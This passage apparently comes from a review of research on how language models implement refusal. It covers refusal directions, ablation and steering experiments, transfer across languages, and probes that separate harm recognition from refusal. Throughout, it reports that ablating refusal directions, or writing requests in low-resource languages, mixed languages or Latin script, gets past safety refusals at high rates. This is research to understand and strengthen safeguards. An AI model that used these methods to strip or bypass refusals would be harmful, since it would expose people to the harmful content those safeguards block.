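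Refusals that come from an instruction may work differently from safety refusals. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared safety refusals with refusals in models told to decline every request. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to control safety refusals, and different methods of computing it gave different directions that worked about equally well. Ablating these directions did little to stop the instructed refusals. Ablating up to five directions computed specifically for instructed refusals also had little effect in Llama, and it made Qwen's replies incoherent.

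Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complicated geometry, but their result could also come from their method. They computed the safety directions from requests alone and the general ones from requests with replies attached, so the general directions may capture the wording of a refusal better than the decision to refuse.

### A shared core and category-specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what different kinds of refusal have in common. For each kind, they ranked features at the last token before the reply by how much more often each feature was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They describe a core of features shared by all 11 kinds, plus features specific to one or a few.

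In Gemma, they report that between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features in each layer appear in all 11 lists. This can't be right, because their own tables show that some pairs of lists share only 731 features. The overlap between pairs is still large, reaching 977 features. But a sparse autoencoder activates few features at a time, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refused requests from answered ones. Such features could make the lists overlap without having much to do with refusal.

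The steering results are better evidence that the highest-ranked features matter. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the directions of the top 10 features and added the result to the model's activations. This raised both refusal and over-refusal, as the original directions had. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

The category-specific features included ones for harassment, assistance with crime and requests to transcribe audio. GPT-4 wrote these labels from examples that activated each feature, and some labels changed with the examples. It described one feature as being about harmful public messages when given prompts from all the benchmarks, but about unsupported media when given only CoCoNot's. So the evidence that category-specific features exist is stronger than the evidence for what each one represents.

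### How one control can have many directions

Overlap between the directions may be part of the explanation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model refuses when the projection onto some control direction exceeds 8, and that a second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the control direction. Adding a vector of length 15 along the second direction raises the control projection by 15 × 0.4 = 6, the same as adding a vector of length 6 along the control direction. A long enough vector along the second direction can therefore cause refusal even when the overlap is modest.

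Ablation can't make up for a weak overlap in this way. If a harmful request's activation has length 11 and lies entirely along the control direction, ablating the second direction removes only 0.4² = 16% of the projection. That leaves 9.24, so the model still refuses. Overlap would therefore explain why all of Joad and colleagues' directions could cause refusal in Gemma, while ablating most of them removed little of it.

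It doesn't explain all of their results. A direction computed from a fixed selection of prompts in the WildGuardMix benchmark removed 76% of Gemma's refusals, while one computed from a different selection removed only 2%. Repeated samples from the benchmark gave nearly parallel directions, so a gap this large probably depends on details of how the researchers chose the prompts or applied the intervention. Directions computed from three prompts of each of the 11 kinds also varied, removing 46% of refusals on average over five draws and 74% at best.

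Overlap with a single control direction can't explain the cones either. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. With four orthogonal basis vectors, they average at most 0.25, so ablating one vector would remove, on average, no more than a quarter of the control projection. In the example, that would leave at least 8.25, and the model would still refuse. The cones' basis vectors had much stronger effects than overlap alone would produce, which suggests that layers interact.

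Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide the most direct evidence that different directions act through the same later process. They obtained refusal vectors by averaging and by two kinds of training, then traced which of the model's internal connections carried each vector's effect to the output. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they used overlapped by about 90%. The connections traced for one vector also reproduced most of another's effect, while randomly chosen sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

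Cosine similarity may also understate how much the vectors share. Cheng and colleagues could set at least 85% of a vector's numbers to zero and keep most of its effect, and the most important numbers in the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict. Two vectors can differ in thousands of numbers that hardly affect refusal and still match in many of those that do.

All three methods used the same kind of contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers added all the vectors at the same layer. The results don't show that hate speech and missing information lead to refusal through the same connections, and they don't rule out several mechanisms earlier in the model. Even Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions could feed into the same later process, because the independence test checks only whether removing one direction changes the other.

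Safety refusals in these open models most likely come from several partly separate inputs that lead to a largely shared response. The cones and independent directions support the separate inputs, while the similar trade-offs and shared connections support the shared response. Safety directions have only a weak effect when a model refuses because it can't do the task or because it was instructed to refuse, which suggests that refusals unrelated to safety share only part of this response.

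### What this implies for new requests

A shared response would help explain why refusal covers so many kinds of harm. A model that has learned to refuse requests about fraud might only need to connect requests about weapons to the same response. As with the ablation experiments, though, this is an inference about training drawn mostly from models that were already trained. Joad and colleagues measured the shared features at the last token before the reply, so these features could belong to the act of refusing and have little to do with recognising harm.

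If each kind of harm has its own input to refusal, a change of wording could weaken one input and leave another intact, even if both lead to the same response. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found signs of inputs that depend on the form of a request. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse disguised harmful requests and examined how its activations changed. One dominant direction predicted refusal, while smaller directions orthogonal to it responded to features such as role-play and fiction. In one example, a direction that responded to the harmful topic contributed positively (0.52) to the dominant direction in a later layer, and one that responded to the fictional setting contributed negatively (−0.11).

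That is a single example, but it suggests how a harmful request could lose some of its push towards refusal when its form changes. The past-tense results suggest that the differences in failure rates between kinds of request arise before the shared response. Past-tense requests got past refusal more often for fraud and malware than for harassment, yet in Gemma the directions for hate speech and help with crimes were more alike than those for any other two of the 11 kinds. The categories and models don't match exactly, but if the directions are that similar, the difference probably comes from how reliably a reworded request activates them. Testing this would require measuring those directions on reworded requests, whereas the directions in these studies came mainly from plain requests in English.

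## Intervention experiments across languages

Arditi and colleagues used English requests to find their refusal directions. If the same direction also controls refusal in other languages, such as Thai and Yoruba, the model may comply with translated requests because they don't activate it strongly enough. If each language needs its own direction, refusal training may never have produced one for some languages.

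*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tests this with PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the English requests that Arditi and colleagues had used into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba, with 572 harmful test requests in each language. They then translated the replies back into English and used WildGuard, a classifier model, to label each one as refusal or compliance. A reply counts as compliance even if it would be of little use.

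Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. It complied with 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean, and less than 12% in each of the other ten languages. Yoruba also had by far the highest compliance rate for the other two models in this comparison, at 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.6% for Gemma-2-9B.

The Yoruba translations were also the least faithful of the 11 checked. When translated back into English, they scored 72 out of 100 for similarity to the original requests, compared with 82 to 91 for the other ten languages. That could explain part of the gap, but an 81-point difference on Llama is too large to blame mainly on translation. Marx and Dunaiski found that bad translation can also make a model look safer than it is.

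The paper calls a language "safety-aligned" for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in that language. It applies the label fairly loosely. Thai counts, for example, although Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21.0% of the Thai requests.

### Ablating one language's direction in another

Ablating a direction computed from English requests with the averaging method steeply raised compliance in every safety-aligned language, including those with a different script from English. The experiments covered all 14 languages and several models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

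That result alone could mean that models handle refusal in English internally, whatever the language of the request. A further test therefore used directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai requests. On all three models tested, ablating any of these directions raised compliance to close to 90% or higher in all the safety-aligned languages, including English. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. A direction from Yoruba did not, except partly on Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do.

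Other work also points to a control shared across languages. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) silenced 0.12% of the neurons they analysed in Qwen3-8B, all of which responded more strongly to unsafe requests in each of six languages. Silencing them raised the average attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1%.

A less controlled comparison suggests that the effects of removing refusal vary more between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports tests of a Llama-3.1-8B model from which third parties had removed refusal. The rate of harmful answers rose in all 12 European languages tested, from 0.6% to 74.7% in English but only from 0.7% to 26.2% in German. This doesn't contradict the PolyRefuse result, because the tests measured harmful answers, not all replies without a refusal. The third parties may also have changed more than one direction.

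### Yoruba and the addition test

Ablation had a large effect even in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction from Gemma-2-9B raised compliance with Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised it above 90%. Most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba therefore depended on a direction that the researchers could find without any Yoruba text.

Adding the direction worked less well. With the English direction added, Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%. The German and Thai directions gave similar results. The researchers conclude that it is hard to induce or remove refusal in a language without safety alignment. That seems too strong for Gemma, since adding the direction roughly halved harmful compliance in Yoruba.

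The effect may be partial because Yoruba requests start from a lower projection. Suppose again that a model refuses when the projection exceeds 8, and that the researchers add a vector of length 5. The model then refuses a request that starts at 4, because it ends at 9, but still answers one that starts at 1, because it ends at only 6. In line with this, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that adding a direction from high-resource languages restored many refusals in low-resource ones, but that they had to add a larger amount.

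### Parallel directions and weaker separation

PolyRefuse explains the transfer and the failures with two claims about geometry. The first is that refusal directions in different languages are roughly parallel. The researchers compared each language's direction with the harmful-minus-harmless differences in the other languages, and found consistently high cosine similarity near the layer where that direction was extracted (around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). If the English and Thai directions are nearly parallel, ablating one removes most of the other.

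The other claim is that harmful and harmless requests are less well separated outside English. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, the harmful and harmless requests form two distinct clusters in English, but the clusters are closer together in other languages. The harmful requests that a model answered lie between the refused ones and the harmless ones.

This position seems to affect the outcome. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between harmful requests a model had answered and those it had refused, then subtracted this difference from the activations of the answered requests. Across six languages, the three models then refused between 75% and 100% of the requests they had previously answered.

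To measure separation, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each request $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance from its activation to the others in its own cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the silhouette score for a language is the average over all its requests. It can range from −1 to 1. If a request is on average 4 units from its own cluster and 8 from the other, its score is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. If the second distance is only 5, the score is 0.2, and if the two distances are equal, it is 0.

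The table combines the compliance rates and silhouette scores from the PolyRefuse study for five languages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: compliance (%) | Gemma-2-9B: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.496 | 9.6 | 0.389 | 0.4 | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.218 | 13.5 | 0.241 | 1.4 | 0.288 |
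| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.227 | 14.9 | 0.196 | 3.1 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.241 | 21.0 | 0.214 | 4.5 | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.317 | 74.0 | 0.288 | 56.6 | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score on every model, as the explanation predicts. But on Llama, Yoruba scores 0.317 and German 0.218, although Llama refuses harmful requests far more reliably in German. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal. Yoruba has the lowest score only on Gemma, where the differences between languages are small. If weak separation were the main cause of failure, and the silhouette score measured it well, Llama should refuse more often in Yoruba than in German.

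The researchers argue that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster is close to the harmless one. The score depends on the ratio of the distances within a cluster to the distances between clusters, so distances of 1 and 2 give 0.5, as do distances of 4 and 8. But a model that refuses when a request's projection exceeds a fixed threshold would behave very differently in the two cases. If the researchers are right, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal, and the high English scores are weaker evidence too.

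Another problem is that the harmless requests come from Alpaca, so a model could separate the two sets in Yoruba by topic without representing much about harm.

*Minionese* avoids much of this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and similar length. Its silhouette scores also use only the part of the activations that a set of harmfulness probes relies on. In three models, separation was high in languages with plenty of training text, lower in those with less, and near zero or negative in Guaraní. These scores fit the explanation much better, though selecting the part of the activations that best separates the requests could itself favour languages in which probes are easy to train.

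Even a reliable low score wouldn't show whether the model had failed to recognise harm. The PolyRefuse measurements come from the layer where the refusal direction works best, which the paper describes as downstream of harm recognition. The two groups could be well separated in an earlier layer or at an earlier token, but poorly separated by the time the model decides whether to refuse.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

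Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so the Yoruba results might not have held for other low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Without intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

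Ivanova then computed a direction from each of four languages and ablated each direction in all four. The table shows the resulting compliance rates, in per cent.

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
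| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The last two columns are easy to misread. Compliance of 92.0% after ablating the Tajik direction on Tajik requests looks like a success, but the model complied just as often before. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining refusal each ablation removed:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

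Here $c_{\text{base}}$ is the compliance rate before ablation and $c_{\text{post}}$ the rate afterwards. A value of 1 means that ablation removed every refusal, and 0 means that it made no difference. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests,

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{-0.157}{0.121} \approx -1.30$$

The negative value means that refusals rose after the ablation, from about 12% to 28%, although removing a refusal direction should reduce them. The cause is unclear, but the vector evidently wasn't causing the model's refusals in Bashkir.

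The English direction appears much more effective after the same correction. It raised compliance by only 10 points in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik, but these increases give Δ values of 0.81 and 0.89, so the few refusals the model produced in these languages mostly depended on the English direction. For comparison, the rise in compliance from 57% to 87% in Yoruba on Gemma gives a Δ of 0.70.

The corrected values are less precise when the starting rate is high. In Tajik the model refused only about 46 of the 572 requests, so a change of five replies moves Δ by more than 0.1. The Belarusian direction has a Δ of 0.13 on Bashkir requests, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Its values on the other three languages range from 0.56 to 0.94.

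Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any of the languages tested. The table supports this for requests in Bashkir and Tajik, and for the Bashkir direction on English requests. But the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English (Δ = 0.30). These effects are large, though well below those of the English direction. The Tajik direction therefore seems to interfere somewhat with refusal in languages where refusal is more common to begin with.

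Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The reductions in Bashkir and Tajik were slightly over half, as in the earlier Yoruba result on Gemma. The model can evidently refuse in these languages when the direction is added. Neither study reports how often the addition also made the models refuse harmless requests in these languages, so these results are not evidence of a usable fix.

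Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, shows why these experiments should also test harmless requests. Raising the projection onto an English refusal direction made Llama-3.1-70B refuse nearly all harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The same method made the smaller Llama-3-8B refuse almost every harmless request too, and Faruna didn't measure this for the 70B model. Many of the smaller models' apparent refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language. In Arabic the method mostly reduced refusals, whereas PolyRefuse found that the English direction transferred to Arabic. The Arabic result needs repeating, because Faruna steered different models in a different way and only one person labelled the replies in the manual check.

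### Why a low-resource direction may not be a refusal direction

The claim that directions are parallel also holds less well in low-resource languages. Ivanova found that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one (cosine similarity −0.01). *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful-minus-harmless differences in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with the English direction. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all the cosine similarities at layer 16 were between −0.15 and 0.15.

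The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 0.46. Oppong and colleagues also calculated how much of the English direction each language's difference reproduced, which depends on the difference's length as well as its angle. This was 27% for Swahili on Llama and below 10% for every other combination. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture changed the angle little. They observed activations but didn't intervene on them. They also warn that the models split words in some of these languages, especially Amharic, into so many fragments that this probably distorts the measurements.

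In Ivanova's ablations, the English direction controls most of the model's refusals in Bashkir, even though the vector computed from Bashkir requests is orthogonal to it. It is therefore more likely that the Bashkir vector isn't a refusal direction than that these low similarities reflect a different refusal mechanism in each low-resource language.

The averaging method finds a refusal direction only if the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones. Suppose that refusing a request adds 10 units to an activation along the true refusal direction, and that the harmful and harmless sets also differ by 4 units in topic, at right angles to it. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, as it roughly does in English, the difference between the averages is 9.5 units of refusal and 4 of topic. Its cosine similarity with the true refusal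 direction is

$$\frac{9.5}{\sqrt{9.5^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.92$$

The similarity is still 0.88 in Belarusian, where the refusal rate is 75%. In Tajik, where the rate is 8%, the refusal part of the vector shrinks to 0.8 units and the similarity falls to 0.20. The Tajik vector therefore mostly represents topic, even though the true refusal direction is the same in all three languages.

This simplified account doesn't explain everything. Ablating a vector with a similarity of 0.20 to the refusal direction would remove only 4% of the projection onto that direction, which is too little to explain the Tajik direction's effect on Belarusian requests. Interactions between layers, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found, might explain the rest.

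To keep the vector tied to refusal, the PolyRefuse procedure discards harmful requests if the model's reply is unlikely to begin like a refusal, for example with "I". When a model seldom refuses, this filter either leaves few examples or keeps requests whose answers begin with the same word but aren't refusals. Choosing the best candidate vector is also difficult, because the model refuses so rarely that removing a vector can't reduce refusals by much.

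The evidence therefore supports a refusal direction shared among the languages in which the model already refuses, including Belarusian and many others besides English. In languages where the model seldom refuses, the failure of a vector computed from that language's own data is weak evidence about whether the language has its own refusal direction. The English direction still has a substantial effect in these languages, so they seem to be at least partly connected to the shared direction.

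Ivanova tested only Qwen2.5-14B, so it is uncertain how far this holds for other models. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which is least reliable for Bashkir. The English direction came from layer 30, but it was most similar to the Bashkir direction around layers 35 to 40 and to the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25, so a vector from another layer might have worked better.

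The separation between harmful and harmless requests tracked refusal rates more closely on this model than on Llama. The silhouette scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, which is almost the same order as the refusal rates. But if refusing a request itself moves the request's activation away from the harmless ones, a model that seldom refuses will have a low score at this layer even when it has recognised the harm.

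## Probing studies: whether the model recognises harm when it fails to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request written in Tajik, it may have failed to recognise the harm (a recognition failure), or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused (an action failure). The fix depends on which failure occurred. A model that can't tell harmful requests in Tajik from harmless ones probably needs more training in Tajik, but one that already can may only need to use that distinction when deciding whether to refuse.

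Silhouette scores from the tokens after the request can't show whether the model recognised the harm, because they may reflect its decision to refuse. To test for recognition, researchers need a place in the prompt where the activations depend on whether the request is harmful and not on what the model is about to do.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's request with the last post-instruction token, which comes just before the reply. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens were missing from the prompt. The whole request is available at both positions, so some of the computation that leads to refusal seems to happen between them.

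When a model handles requests correctly, it refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so these requests can't show whether its activations reflect harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at requests the models had handled wrongly. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for harmful requests the model had answered, and did the same for harmless requests it had refused.

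The model's mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, where harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests. At the last post-instruction token, the mistakes grouped by the model's behaviour, and the same requests were closer to the harmless ones. None of the requests used a disguise or a special prompting technique.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the later position might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly, so that the model answers a harmful request because it has misjudged it by then. The groups would look the same either way, so the researchers used interventions. They took a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, although adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests.

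To find out what each direction changes, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The second of these results is ambiguous by itself, because a direction that only makes a model produce negative words would also lead to "No". The harmful requests are more informative, because the model normally answered "Certainly" to them and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely, so this one seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

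*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar separation in reasoning models. The researchers asked a model to classify a harmful request. It labelled the request safe when they steered it away from the harmfulness direction, and replied that it couldn't assist when they steered it away from a compliance direction.

Models also keep information about harm after someone edits or trains them not to refuse. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared chat models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, from four families, with versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. A harm direction separated harmful from harmless English requests almost equally well in both versions. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed how it represented their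 harmfulness.

These results show that a model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse, but not how often this explains a particular kind of failure. Some attacks that disguise a request lower the refusal signal and others lower the harmfulness signal, according to *HARC* (2026). For translated requests, researchers have mostly measured how well a single score separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each language.

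### A good score with the wrong threshold

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above 2. In every language, the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmful requests average 4 and harmless ones average 0. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the model refuses 97.7% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones.

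In a low-resource language, the averages are 1.8 and −1. More than half of the harmful requests now fall below the threshold, and the model refuses only 42% of them. But the score still separates the two kinds of request well. Researchers often measure this with the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ here, so

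$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.8 - (-1)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.976$$

where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If we lower the threshold to 0.4, halfway between the averages, the model refuses 92% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones. This was an action failure, and moving the threshold repairs most of it.

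Now suppose the averages are 0.3 and 0. The AUC is 0.58, and no threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones well. A threshold low enough to refuse 92% of the harmful requests would also refuse 86% of the harmless ones. Judged by this score alone, the model has failed to recognise the harm.

| Invented case | Average, harmful | Average, harmless | AUC | Harmful refused at threshold 2 | Harmless refused at threshold 2 |
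|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Lower scores, good separation | 1.8 | −1 | 0.976 | 42.1% | 0.1% |
| Poor separation | 0.3 | 0 | 0.584 | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can show that a model recognises harmful requests it doesn't refuse, but it can also make a score look more useful than it is. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, and found an AUC of 0.94. But at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless requests, the classifier caught just 30% of harmful ones.

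### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues found a shift like the one in the second row. They extended the PolyRefuse dataset to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. The models also refused about 10% of harmless requests in these languages.

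The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored each request by its projection onto that direction. The AUC was well above chance in every low-resource language and above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused. Harmful requests in the low-resource languages had lower scores on average. The researchers conclude that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of these failures.

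That conclusion is reasonable, but recognition could still be weak at an AUC of 0.85. If we again assume normal scores, and a threshold that refuses 10% of harmless requests, a model could refuse 57% of harmful requests at an AUC of 0.85 and 85% at 0.95. The models refused 43.9%, which is 44 points below their rate in high-resource languages. A better threshold would therefore recover only about 13 of those points at an AUC of 0.85, but 41 at 0.95. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that weak recognition and a poorly placed threshold could both contribute to the gap even when the AUC looks high.

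A better test of the action-failure account is whether recalibration restores refusal. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and ablated that direction when it labelled the request harmless.

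They measured selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. In the low-resource languages, the models averaged 34.0 points with no intervention and 54.5 with the new method. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, were tested with the same examples. CAST made almost no difference, averaging 33.6 points, and AdaSteer lowered the average to 6.8 by making the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

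Recalibration therefore raised selectivity, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, by about 20 points. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. That is a substantial improvement for 64 examples per language, but selectivity in the high-resource languages was about 87 points without recalibration.

The remaining failures differed between the models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the remaining unrefused harmful requests as harmless, so most of these were failures to detect harm, at least by this classifier. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of such requests as harmful, and the model answered them even with the direction added. This was most striking in Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of the harmful requests but Qwen still answered 52% of all harmful requests after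 the intervention. Changing the classifier's threshold wouldn't help with requests it had already labelled harmful. The direction may produce refusal less reliably in Amharic, or the amount added may have been too small.

Llama's remaining failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. Llama was the only model that did worse when the researchers calibrated the classifier on high-resource languages alone, with selectivity falling from 26.6 to 19.0 points. With the target-language examples, selectivity rose to 41.5 points.

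The absolute refusal rates may be slightly too high. When people checked 600 of the automatic judge's labels, they disagreed with 45, and in 32 of those the judge had counted an answer as a refusal. The AUC results don't depend on this judge, because they are calculated from the labels of the requests.

### Four kinds of multilingual text

*Minionese* reports results for 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Spanish in the first to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in the fourth. The researchers took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and paired each with a harmless request of the same structure. They prepared four versions of every pair: a full translation, a mixture of English and the other language, a translation in a changed script, and a version that Google Translate translated into the language, back to English and into the language again. They tested Llama-3.1-8B,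 Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

In this study, an attack counts as successful if a judge model doesn't label the response a refusal, so the success rates include answers that would be useless to an attacker.

With full translation, Llama's rate rose from about 8% in the first tier to over 70% in the third and fourth, including 100% in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu. Qwen's rate was highest in Swahili, at 96%. Aya was generally more resistant, but its rate reached 95% in Swahili, which is only in the third tier. The amount of text available in a language is evidently an imperfect guide to how well refusal carries over to it.

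Translating the text back and forth raised some rates sharply, from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama. The paper attributes this to changes in phrasing that make harm harder to detect. But repeated translation can also make a request vaguer, and a model may be right to answer the vaguer version.

Mixed-language requests were the most consistent across the tiers. In the fourth tier, Llama's rates were 82% with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu, and Aya's were 62% with both. The paper suggests that mixing languages disrupts the model's identification of the language, but leaves testing this to future work. A simpler explanation is that the researchers translated only the words that distinguished a harmful request from its harmless match, so the model had to recognise the harm from the words it was least likely to know, without help from the surrounding English.

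Writing Korean, Chinese or Hindi in Latin letters led to rates of 97% to 99% on Llama. Korean and Chinese are in the first two tiers, so a shortage of training text in those languages can't be the main cause. The model has probably seen much less of these languages in Latin letters than in their usual scripts, and its refusal training may have included none.

The results for languages that already use Latin letters are harder to believe. Converting Yoruba or Scottish Gaelic to Latin letters should change very little, but Qwen's rate was 0% for both, compared with 75% and 90% for the ordinary translations. A mistake in preparing or judging these texts seems more likely than a real gain in safety.

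All three models refused much less reliably in the third tier of languages than in the second. Llama and Aya each refused in 75% of the second tier's combinations of language and text version, but in only 31% of the third tier's. Qwen's rate fell from 88% to 50%. Each of these two tiers has only four languages, so the drop may depend a lot on which languages the researchers put in the third tier.

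### What the Minionese probes found

The researchers then trained a separate harmfulness probe for each language and layer. In the first three tiers, the probes had AUCs of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. This agrees with Aziz and colleagues' results, and it is stronger evidence of action failure because the harmful and harmless requests in each matched pair had the same structure.

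The probes did worse in the fourth tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu they were close to chance in the late layers of all three models. *Minionese* concludes that the representation of harm itself breaks down in these languages, which would be a recognition failure.

The paper also measures the smallest angle between the set of directions that the probes use in each language and the set they use in English. The angle was 40° to 65° for the first tier and 85° to 90° for the fourth. The authors infer that harm in low-resource languages is represented along directions that hardly overlap with the ones that lead to refusal.

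That inference is weak for two reasons. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so a probe that had learned nothing would give the same result. A large angle also doesn't mean a direction from one setting is useless in another. Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from all the tokens of a prompt and one from its final token alone. The two were about 73° apart, but each separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.9 when applied to the activations used to compute the other.

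In another analysis, the researchers used the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. They fitted five orthogonal directions to each model's activations and measured how far apart each direction placed harmful and harmless requests. The first direction separated them in English and, on average, less strongly in other languages. Outside English, the other four barely separated them or reversed their order. If refusal has several directions in English, most of them may not carry over to other languages.

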